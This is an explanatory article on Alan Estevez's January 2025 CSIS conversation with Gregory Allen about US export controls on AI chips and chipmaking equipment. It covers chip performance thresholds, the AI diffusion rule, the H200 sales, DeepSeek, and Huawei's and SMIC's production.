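# Alan Estevez and Gregory Allen at CSIS on AI chip export controls, 14 January 2025

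## The session and the case Estevez made

On the afternoon of 14 January 2025, Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, spent an hour on stage at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell or send abroad. Since October 2022 the Biden administration had used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Estevez, whose agency wrote those rules, had six days left in office. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS and used to work at the Defense Department's AI centre.

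The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Estevez took over the agency in April 2022 after the Senate confirmed him unanimously, according to BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Welcomes Under Secretary Alan Estevez* (2022). He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, finishing as the second most senior official for weapons buying and logistics, and then worked at the consultancy Deloitte.

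The event page, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025), lists the session for 14 January 2025, from 2:00 to 3:00 pm. The transcript CSIS published under the same title is headed "January 14, 2024", but the year must be a mistake. Estevez refers to "our rule yesterday on AI diffusion", which BIS released on 13 January 2025, and Allen remarks during the session that the Biden administration is in its last couple of weeks. The rule set worldwide licensing terms for advanced AI chips and for the learned numbers ("weights") of the most capable closed AI models. Allen discussed it on the day of its release in a podcast, CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

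BIS was issuing rules at an unusual pace. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, count four far-reaching updates in the administration's final months, including two on 2 December 2024 that added 140 companies to a trade restriction list. Estevez told the audience to expect two more rules the next day. Brett Fortnam of the trade publication Inside U.S. Trade asked him why BIS was in a rush. Estevez answered that a new team can lose months finding out whom to talk to and how to issue a rule, and that he wanted to leave his successor no unresolved issues. He added that the diffusion rule came with a 120-day period for discussion, so the next administration would have time to change it.

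Estevez and Allen had already appeared together on 6 December 2022, at the CSIS event *Improving Export Controls Enforcement Using Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). With William Reinsch, a CSIS trade specialist who once held Estevez's job, they presented a report on better technology for enforcement. The first big chip rule was then two months old, and Estevez expected no "massive changes" to it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). He also said that China's commerce ministry had become more willing to allow end-use checks, in which US officials verify that a buyer still has the goods and is using them properly. He had "full confidence" that allies would agree to similar controls, as Japan and the Netherlands later did. His forecast about the rule was less accurate, since BIS changed the rule's chip thresholds in October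 2023. In January 2025 he said that the agency "had the parameter wrong".

### Licences, the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The basic tool is the export licence. A company must apply to BIS for one before it ships a controlled item to a restricted destination, and the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. BIS can announce in advance how it will treat a class of applications. "Case by case" review leaves the outcome open, while under a "presumption of denial" the company should expect a refusal. In October 2022, Estevez gave the example of chip factories in China in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Plants belonging to allied firms would get case-by-case review, and Chinese-owned plants would face a presumption of denial. He also disputed the common claim that BIS approved 95 per cent of licences for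 China. He put the rate nearer 67 per cent, and pointed out that the statistics leave out companies that don't apply, as most don't when they expect a refusal.

The Entity List imposes licence requirements based on who receives the goods. It names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals, and according to BIS's *Entity List*, sales to them may need a licence even for ordinary items that could otherwise go to the same country freely. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how officials will judge the application. This is why Estevez told his CNAS audience that the list is "not really a blacklist", as he could still let a listed company buy a less advanced tool. BIS started the list in February 1997 to flag buyers who might pass goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or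 foreign policy. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides whom to add or remove.

Subsidiaries have been a weak point in the controls. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. In a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez said he had considered such a rule while in office and decided against it. He argued that some affiliates are harmless, and he preferred that BIS do its own research and list the ones that mattered.

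Neither tool would do much about AI chips if it reached only goods leaving American ports. Much of what BIS protects "isn't even made in the United States", as Estevez put it at CSIS. The foreign direct product rule covers the gap. Under the regulation, BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item from a foreign factory falls under US export law if it passes two tests:

- **Product.** The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
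- **Destination or buyer.** For advanced computing chips, this takes in shipments to China and a long list of other countries, and also shipments anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

Estevez told CNAS in 2022 that the export controls meant a Chinese company couldn't design a top-end AI chip, have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it, and take delivery.

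Estevez was wary of the rule because it reaches into allied countries' industries. At CSIS he advised his successors against using it "willy-nilly" on a country that hosts US forces when they could negotiate an agreement. He gave much the same reason in 2026 for disliking the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the rule to chipmaking equipment. But he also told The Wire China that some governments would have preferred that Washington invoke the rule, because they could then blame the United States for the lost sales.

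### What Estevez argued

Estevez began with AI's military uses. He said that AI has many commercial uses but also improves command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, and that future models, unlike those available in January 2025, would help with cyber attacks and biological development. The controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were meant to impede China's ability to build large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that could threaten the United States and its allies. Estevez told Allen that this concern was behind every rule since October 2022, though his emphasis had shifted somewhat. When he defended the first rule at CNAS, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, he talked about radar, missile seekers, precision-guided weapons and China's surveillance of its own population.

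He then argued that the controls affect only the top of the market. "There's lots of trade going on," he said. In 2022 he had specified that he was leaving alone chips of 28 nanometres and above, an older generation used in washing machines and car airbags. The administration called this approach a small yard with a high fence, meaning tight controls on a few technologies. Estevez raised the size of the yard himself, expecting to be asked about it, and said that the threat and the technology define it, "and technology moves". That is a reasonable answer from a regulator, but it sets no outer limit. Chips that were at the top of the market in 2022 aren't there now, and he didn't say when BIS should stop controlling the older ones.

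Estevez's central claim was that the controls could delay China's development of advanced models but not prevent it. On whether they would stop China, he said "the realistic answer is no", because China has very good engineers, many of them from the same universities as their American counterparts, and they would find new methods. But the United States could refuse to let its own best technology speed them up. He said China is a sovereign country and may modernise its military, but "they just shouldn't be doing it with our stuff". He called export controls "a hurdle, a bump in the path", and he believed they had impeded China's work on the highest-end chips and on the models that would be threatening "in the near term".

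Estevez did not estimate the length of the delay, which would be hard to do because it depends on where China would have been without the controls. Allen, not Estevez, gave the figures that people quote from the session as evidence, on the output of Chinese chip plants and on the AI company DeepSeek. Estevez said he agreed with Allen's assessment, then added that he was always hesitant to say "we're doing well", because that was "the road to oblivion".

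If controls only gain the United States time, their value depends on how it uses that time. Estevez therefore concluded that the country "still needs to run faster". Allen suggested that the controls were "necessary, but not sufficient", and Estevez agreed.

He also discussed the controls that a coalition of 38 countries placed on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and a rule BIS had finished that day against Chinese and Russian components in internet-connected cars.

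### Raimondo's remark and other questions

Allen was a sympathetic interviewer. His report on the October 2022 controls had urged BIS to add every Chinese company designing AI chips to the Entity List and to get the staff it needed (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). At the session he called the equipment shortage at Chinese chip plants "a phenomenal outcome" and presented his figures as an endorsement of what Estevez had done. He also raised two standard criticisms, that the controls hasten China's drive for self-sufficiency and that BIS's fines are small compared with the illegal sales. The more awkward questions mostly came from reporters and people watching online. Karen Freifeld of Reuters asked how far US policy had failed, given that the Chinese technology company Huawei seemed only to have grown stronger.

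An online questioner asked whether Estevez's boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, was calling the BIS strategy foolish when she told the Wall Street Journal three weeks earlier that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, also quoted her as saying that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme of support for American chipmaking and research, "matters more than export controls".

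Estevez said no. He compared his work to "running down an alley throwing garbage cans behind me", which helps only if one keeps running. He took Raimondo to mean that money for domestic chipmaking was critical, and said there was "no stronger advocate" than her for giving BIS more resources. The rest of her interview mostly supports his reading. Asia Times quotes her calling the controls "speed bumps" and adding "We have to run faster", which is close to his own phrase. But Ward and Fitch report her as saying that the efforts to restrict China's access to technology haven't held back its progress, whereas Estevez thought they had. This is a stronger statement than the one he defended, though it is the reporters' paraphrase and so weak evidence of her view.

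The Wire China put the remark to him again in 2026, and he replied, "There's a time limit on how good these controls are going to be." He said they were worth having only until China could make something as good, a condition for ending a control that he had not offered at CSIS. He thought China had not reached that point, "certainly on the advanced chips, and definitely not on the equipment". His standard for success was looser, since almost any remaining American lead would meet it. When the interviewer observed that Chinese AI companies were by some measures about level with American ones, Estevez replied that his team had never expected a huge gap and had wanted to keep it as large as they could.

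Several questions were about allies and the incoming Trump administration. Estevez told both Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times and Ana Swanson of the New York Times that the new team should sustain the alliances and build on them. Allen suggested a Cold War precedent, COCOM, the Western body that coordinated controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. He said the United States had in effect made cooperation on export controls a condition of its nuclear protection. Estevez called COCOM "a bad antecedent" because the Soviet economy was isolated behind the iron curtain, while the American, European and Asian economies are entangled with China's.

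Another online questioner, "Peter L.", noted that former BIS officials often become lawyers or lobbyists for companies that want weaker controls, and asked when this is ethical. Estevez talked mainly about the companies and didn't really address officials changing sides. He said that companies exist to make money and that it is "not unethical at all" for them to press their case with Congress or with him. He added that lawyers earn their living from clients, and that people deserve good representation. When he weighed what companies told him, he said, national security decided the matter, but a control that reduced a company's capacity to innovate too much would itself be a security risk. In 2022 he had told CNAS more bluntly that "we do not balance trade with national security."

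In May 2025 the law firm Covington (2025) announced Estevez's appointment as a senior advisor ("a non-lawyer") in its foreign investment review and trade controls practices. In January 2026 he argued against relaxing the chip controls in comments to Inside U.S. Trade that the firm summarised in *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026). He said that selling advanced chips to China would help it narrow the gap in AI, and that American companies had plenty of other markets.

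## Which chips may be sold, and to whom

Allen asked Estevez how his thinking had developed from one chip rule to the next. Estevez said that the security concern about AI had stayed the same, but that in October 2022 "we didn't get the parameter exactly right." The parameter was the technical line between AI chips that needed a licence for China and chips that companies could ship there freely. Estevez put the error down to inexperience, saying that he had never made a semiconductor and hardly anyone on his team had either. The Commerce Department then set up an office to run the CHIPS Act programme, which gave him colleagues who knew how to make chips. He also spent a lot of time with Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and with model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

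### The 2022 and 2023 thresholds

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met thresholds for both computing power and the speed of its interconnect, the link to other chips. To measure computing power, BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results.

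A chip with a slow enough interconnect could therefore be sold however powerful it was. The H100, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. Its interconnect runs at 900 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions for restriction. For the Chinese market Nvidia made the H800, which had the same computing power, more than three times the threshold. It was legal to sell because Nvidia had cut the interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second.

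BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition. BIS kept the measure of computing power, now called total processing performance (TPP), and made a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own to require a licence for a data-centre chip. The new rule immediately covered the H800. BIS said it had learned that some chips the 2022 rule did not restrict could train AI models nearly as well as those it did, which supports Estevez's account.

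A buyer could get around a limit on TPP alone by linking more, smaller chips. BIS tried to prevent this with a limit on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if its density is 5.92 or more. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be about 19, because the area shrinks along with the performance.

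Brett Fortnam of Inside U.S. Trade asked Estevez whether China could use parallel processing to get the same results as the restricted chips, apparently with a workaround of this sort in mind. Estevez said he wasn't aware of anything in the diffusion rule that would allow it. He didn't mention that BIS had rewritten the chip test in 2023 partly because of such workarounds.

BIS also created a lower tier for chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. Exporters could send these to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale. Nvidia again designed a chip to fall below this tier's threshold. Its H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, and at that density the lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400.

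| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Caught by the 2022 test? | Caught by the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Any fixed threshold encourages chipmakers to design chips that fall just below it. But Nvidia's Chinese customers lost much more performance under the 2023 threshold than under the 2022 one. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H800's computing power, although its fast memory makes it better at running trained models than you would expect from its TPP.

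Companies complained that BIS had issued the 2022 rule without enough consultation. BIS replied that it had consulted its industry advisory committees, and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. That is a fair defence of acting quickly, but the speed also meant that BIS got the parameter wrong at first, and for about a year Chinese companies could buy chips that it would have preferred to stop.

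### DeepSeek

Allen's example of the consequences was DeepSeek, which he described as usually regarded as China's best developer of frontier AI models. A few weeks before the session, DeepSeek had released V3, an open model trained on H800s, which Allen called "really competitive" with Meta's on some measures. He linked this to Estevez's admission about the threshold, treating V3 as evidence that the control was badly drawn rather than that controls in general are futile. He added that DeepSeek's chief executive had called export controls the company's biggest challenge, ahead of financing and staff.

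The point about the H800 is sound. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them, and Chinese companies could buy them legally until the 2023 rule, so V3 doesn't show that the 2023 threshold fails, or that it works. The evidence for that would be what DeepSeek managed to build later, when it could no longer buy such chips openly. V3 does suggest that limiting interconnect speed was a weak control, since good engineers could work around it.

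The chief executive was in a position to know, so his complaint is better evidence that the controls hurt, but it doesn't show how much. A company short of chips can still stay close to the leaders by using its chips more efficiently, and people who think the controls have backfired say the shortage pushed Chinese companies to do that. Estevez rejects this, and told The Wire China in 2026 that China would have put the same effort into AI whatever Washington did.

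The hardware behind DeepSeek's later models is in dispute. The Wire China notes that Huawei announced in April 2026 that DeepSeek had adapted its latest model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, while some reports suggest that DeepSeek trained it on restricted Nvidia chips. Estevez thought the Ascend work was more about inference, or running a finished model, than about training. If he and those reports are right, DeepSeek still depended on American chips for training, which is the harder part, and somebody was getting them past the controls, a conclusion that both critics and defenders of the controls can cite in their favor.

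### The AI diffusion rule

Controls on sales to China do little if a Chinese company can buy the chips through a subsidiary in another country. BIS had cited reports of this in 2023, when it extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS wanted the largest clusters of chips, which could train the most advanced models, to be in places where the risk of theft or diversion was comparatively low.

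The exceptions and quotas divided the world into three groups. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sales to 18 "key allies and partners" would face no restrictions. The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries, including friendly ones such as Poland, Israel and Switzerland, were in a middle tier. Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* by the law firm Perkins Coie. A country could double its quota by giving certain assurances in an agreement with the US government.

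Large data-centre companies could get round the national quotas by becoming validated end users, which BIS had vetted and which didn't need a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds. "Universal" status was for companies headquartered in a short list of trusted countries. "National" status was open to companies from almost anywhere outside the embargoed group, and gave them a separate allocation of chips for each host country. Chips allocated under either status didn't count against the host country's quota. Both kinds of company had to meet security conditions covering ownership, staff, supply chain and computer systems, including the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud services.

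The rule also covered model weights, for the first time. BIS reasoned that weights are the valuable part of a model, because the basic designs are often public and whoever steals the weights avoids the cost of training. The control applied only to the most advanced closed models, so it didn't cover models whose developers publish the weights, as Meta and DeepSeek do. Atsushi Sumikawa, a master's student at Georgetown University, asked Estevez how BIS could enforce it when American AI companies employ so many foreign researchers. Estevez answered that companies don't want their weights moved around the world either, and would do what was necessary to protect them. Companies plausibly do want this, but they may not be able to stop a foreign intelligence service, which was the reason for having security conditions.

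Estevez said at CSIS that the rule let "normal business" go on, such as a bank building a server farm. He said a purchase like that "doesn't even require a license", and he put the cap at 1,700 chips. That number is right for chips of the H100's class. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, gives the low-volume limit as 26.9 million TPP, which is about 1,700 chips at 15,800 TPP each. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, a buyer of more powerful chips would get fewer of them. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, would reach the limit at around 750 chips.

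His example also left out some conditions. The limit applied to each end user over a calendar year, though the White House's wording might suggest that it applied to each order. The exception also didn't cover sales through distributors, so a bank that bought its servers that way would have had to find another exception or apply for a licence.

According to the notice, the limit is well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. That seems a little optimistic, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, only about a fifth more than the limit. Two buyers working together could have assembled more than that without a licence.

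The main complaint about the rule was that it treated friendly countries as suspects. The Trump administration adopted this complaint in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said in its *News and Updates* that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Estevez answered, at CSIS and again in 2026, that the rule allowed a generous number of chips. He told The Wire China that a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with Washington could get more chips than anyone would really need in a short period.

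That addresses the quantities better than the complaint, because a Polish or Swiss company would still have needed Washington's approval for something its German competitor could buy without it. Estevez "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule", though he didn't say which. He defended the method, under which a buyer of many chips accepts rules on cyber security, physical security and remote access. In the Middle East, he said, he worried more about remote access by Chinese companies than about diversion of the chips.

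When The Wire China's interviewer said that the Trump administration had scrapped the rule, Estevez replied, "It's still on the books." He was right. The Commerce Department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. The GAO knew of no steps the department had taken to finish. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS's announcements up to 16 November 2026 include no formal rescission.

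This left companies in an odd position. In June 2025 Laird, an adviser who works mostly with smaller firms, told one of BIS's advisory committees that she would "not feel comfortable" telling a client to ignore the rule entirely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025).

The Trump administration has made deals with particular governments instead of setting quotas for every country. In July 2026 BIS approved the United Arab Emirates government and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without a licence. The announcement cites the country's commitment to preventing diversion and its promise to match its domestic spending with investment in American data centres. Estevez had said earlier that he saw "no problem" with Gulf deals if they included rules on physical security, cyber security and remote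 access.

### The H200 and the purpose of the controls

The larger change concerned China itself and began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS put this into effect on 13 January 2026. It now reviews licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of under a presumption of denial. The H200 still needs a licence for China because BIS didn't raise the 2023 threshold.

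An applicant has to show that the sale won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including customer screening. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. These terms protect American buyers from shortages and give BIS some information about who gets the chips, but they don't make the chips less useful for training.

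The Chinese government hesitated to let H200s in. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs authorities had told agents not to bring the chips into the country, and later that month that the government had approved a first batch. Estevez thinks China would prefer to make its own advanced chips, which may explain the hesitation. In mid-November 2026, BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in other countries to try to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips there. It had announced no further change to the H200 policy by then, so as of December 2026 a Chinese company may still be able to get an H200 legally.

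Estevez said of the decision, "It's not something I would have done." He was right to call the H200 "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". Its TPP, the same as the H100's, is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's.

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and pay for American research. Estevez called the claim about dependence "a specious argument". He said China's practice in other industries has been to learn a technology, undercut the market and then own it, so any dependence would be temporary. On the lost revenue, he only quoted Raimondo's remark that "Democracy is good for business." He also told Inside U.S. Trade, in remarks summarised by Covington, that American chips would serve as the foundation for Chinese AI. He said security officials worry about the military usefulness of the resulting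 models, whoever made the hardware.

His objection is consistent with his condition for ending a control, that China can make something as good, because he doesn't think it can yet. His argument about dependence may not settle the matter. If China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, as he believes, then refusing to sell won't speed that up, but selling may not either. The case against selling the H200 depends on how much the chips would add to China's AI in the meantime, which he and the administration evidently judge differently.

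They also differ about what the controls are for. At CSIS, Victoria Guida of Politico asked Estevez how much he thought about economic competition with China. He said it should be an easy question but wasn't, because national and economic security overlap. He said his legal authority "is about national security" and that he wasn't trying to stifle competition. Another part of the government had just opened a trade investigation into cheap Chinese chips, which he considered an economic matter and not his responsibility.

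The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave Estevez his authority, treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a requirement of national security. BIS quoted that language in the diffusion rule and gave preserving the US lead in the global AI industry as one reason for the rule. The GAO's description of the act also includes support for "economic objectives". So Estevez could honestly say that he acted for national security while protecting an industry's lead. His successor, Jeffrey Kessler, can use the same idea to justify selling chips. He defended the H200 sales on the ground that they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

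Trump said the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds from the H200, but a share of the revenue does nothing to reduce the chip's military value. When The Wire China asked Estevez whether the controls were still a security tool and not something to bargain with in trade talks, he said that this would be his view, "but obviously that's not where this current administration is." He didn't rule out bargaining altogether, since governments in arms control talks give up things they consider core to their security in exchange for a greater deal. He expected the administration to present any concession on chips in that way, but did not say what China would have to offer to make selling the H200 worthwhile.

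## Chipmaking in China: SMIC, Huawei and TSMC

BIS also restricts exports of the machines that make chips, because a ban on selling AI chips to China would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. A few companies dominate the market for these machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, leads in lithography, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make machines that deposit thin layers of material on the wafer and etch away parts of those layers.

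### Advanced chips from older machines

Lithography machines can print finer lines with light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide in one exposure. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and the best of them can print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Estevez credits the first Trump administration with blocking those sales.

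A manufacturer that has only DUV machines can still make finer lines by printing them in stages, a technique called multi-patterning. It splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones, then exposes and etches the wafer for each in turn, so that the second set of lines falls between the first. Every extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. The extra steps also lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work. If each of 30 extra steps went right 99 per cent of the time, only about 74 per cent of the chips would survive them. A low yield makes each working chip more expensive.

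Estevez told CSIS that you would "fall on your face" using multi-patterning for profit, but that a subsidised company could make "a lot of chips at low yields". He said that TSMC had tried it in the 2010s and then waited for EUV machines before going further. This undersells the technique a little, because TSMC put its first 7-nanometre chips into mass production in 2018 with DUV machines alone, and Apple bought them. (The "7" names a generation of technology and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) So multi-patterning can be profitable at 7 nanometres for a company with experienced engineers and unrestricted access to equipment. It gets much harder in later generations, where a subsidy would matter most.

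SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), had already reached 7 nanometres before BIS issued its first big rule. War on the Rocks argued that it was therefore unrealistic to expect the controls to make SMIC go backwards, and that they should be judged by how much they impeded it. Estevez had made a similar argument when Karen Freifeld of Reuters asked him about Huawei's growing strength. He said that controls aren't meant to put a company out of business, that the Chinese state would support Huawei whatever he did, and that a 7-nanometre chip in a phone was not a security concern in itself.

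### The rule of 2 December 2024

Estevez described the December 2024 rule as his adjustment to the low-yield strategy. BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls. Much of that equipment was for deposition and etching, which a factory needs more of when it replaces one EUV exposure with several DUV ones. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. A Chinese company that made enough processors would still need this memory, and nearly all of it came from two South Korean companies and one American one.

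The Entity List additions were aimed at the next possible workaround, China building its own chipmaking machines. Estevez said that BIS had put "120 Chinese indigenous toolmakers" on the list, denying them the parts they needed to copy the foreign tools they were reverse engineering. Reuters counted over 100 toolmakers among the rule's 140 additions, along with nearly two dozen semiconductor companies and two investment firms, so Estevez's figure is about right. The toolmakers include Naura, a leading Chinese equipment company.

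### Allen's figures on SMIC

Allen argued that the equipment controls were working, based partly on a conversation with someone who had been talking to people in Huawei's supply chain. He said that SMIC was "stuck" at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month because it was short of deposition and etching equipment, and that only 20 per cent of the chips coming off the line were usable as of November 2024. From this he concluded that "the alternative to American AI chips is no AI chips."

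The equipment bottleneck is plausible, given what multi-patterning requires. The yield figure may have been out of date. In February 2025 the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips was close to 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent about a year earlier. Even a 20 per cent yield is less serious for SMIC's business as a whole than it sounds, because smaller chips are less likely to contain a defect. Huawei's Ascend 910B covers more than six square centimetres. If defects fall at random and 20 per cent of chips that size work, then nearly 80 per cent of one-square-centimetre phone chips from the same line should work. This helps explain how Huawei could sell millions of phones while it was short of AI chips.

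Allen's conclusion does not follow from his two numbers. Roughly 80 chips the size of a 910B fit on a wafer, so a 20 per cent yield gives about 16 that work. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could have made nearly four million a year if it had made nothing else. Actual output was far lower. Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese customers. Even if all of them were the newer Ascend 910C, which combines two processors in one package, making them would take only a small part of 20,000 wafers a month. Either SMIC was making far fewer wafers, or it used most of them for other products, or Huawei ran short of something else, such as memory.

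Kessler's estimate supports a narrower version of Allen's claim. In 2025 a buyer in, say, Malaysia who couldn't get Nvidia chips had little chance of getting Huawei ones in quantity. China itself always had some domestic AI chips, and it had many more by 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said a year later that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though he was relying on Huawei's own data. Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) gives a projection that Ascend will have about 60 per cent of the Chinese market by the end of the year.

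Market share is a poor measure of how well the equipment controls work, though, because Nvidia has nearly left the market. Supply is a better measure, and the 2026 evidence on it is more favorable to Allen. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China than the country's ability to design chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei conceded in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand, even as it brought forward the training version of its next Ascend chip by nine months.

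Chinese chips also lag in quality. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's latest phone processor showed SMIC fitting circuits more densely than before but still trailing its foreign rivals badly on energy efficiency. Hart puts the 910C at 60 to 70 per cent of the performance of the H100, a 2022 chip, in running language models. Estevez told The Wire China that Chinese companies have to string together more chips that "are not as good" and use more power. He thought they would catch up if they had the right equipment.

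### The chips TSMC made

As his third piece of evidence, Allen said he had also "heard" that TSMC, not SMIC, had made a "supermajority" of all the Ascend 910B chips in existence. Other evidence supports this. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC-made processor inside. In March 2025 Allen published a CSIS report in which government officials put the number of these processors at more than two million. A year after its first teardown, TechInsights found TSMC processors in the 910C too, so Huawei was evidently still using up its stock.

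Allen told Estevez that this showed how effectively the equipment controls had degraded SMIC. It probably does, since Huawei would be unlikely to take the risk if SMIC could meet its needs. But it also shows a serious failure of the chip controls, because two million processors is several times what Huawei could make in China in a year. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, and in 2022 Estevez had told his CNAS audience that the controls ruled out exactly this. At CSIS he said, "I think we've done a fine job in doing that", apparently about cutting off Huawei's supply from abroad. When Allen brought up TSMC, Estevez said only that the company had worked with BIS on stopping it.

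The processors seem to have reached Huawei through another TSMC customer. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it when the match was discovered. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. A foundry works from its customer's design and relies largely on the customer to say what the chip is for and who will use it, so a company willing to lie could get a restricted chip made.

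Estevez promised two rules for the next day, one of them on "compliance around semiconductors". This was the foundry due-diligence rule, which BIS released on 15 January 2025, the same day it added Sophgo to the Entity List. Under the rule, a foundry must now presume that any logic chip of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later is a restricted AI chip, unless it can show otherwise. It can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer qualifies as trusted under the rule. Otherwise, the chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion), and either the foundry or a packaging company approved by BIS must vouch for the count.

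Counting transistors is a sensible test because the foundry can do it without trusting the customer, who would find it harder to disguise a chip's size than its purpose. But the rule came too late to keep Huawei from getting the processors it already had, and it only helps with foundries that want to obey American law.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Allen asked Estevez about the criticism that export controls were accelerating China's efforts to replace American technology. This is the most serious objection to the policy because, if it is right, the controls delay China by a few years but create a permanent competitor. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency was "no longer optional", and that Huawei executives have openly acknowledged the role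 of US policy. A contributor to CSIS's debate *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* calls the controls "a self-inflicted wound" that deprives Washington of its leverage.

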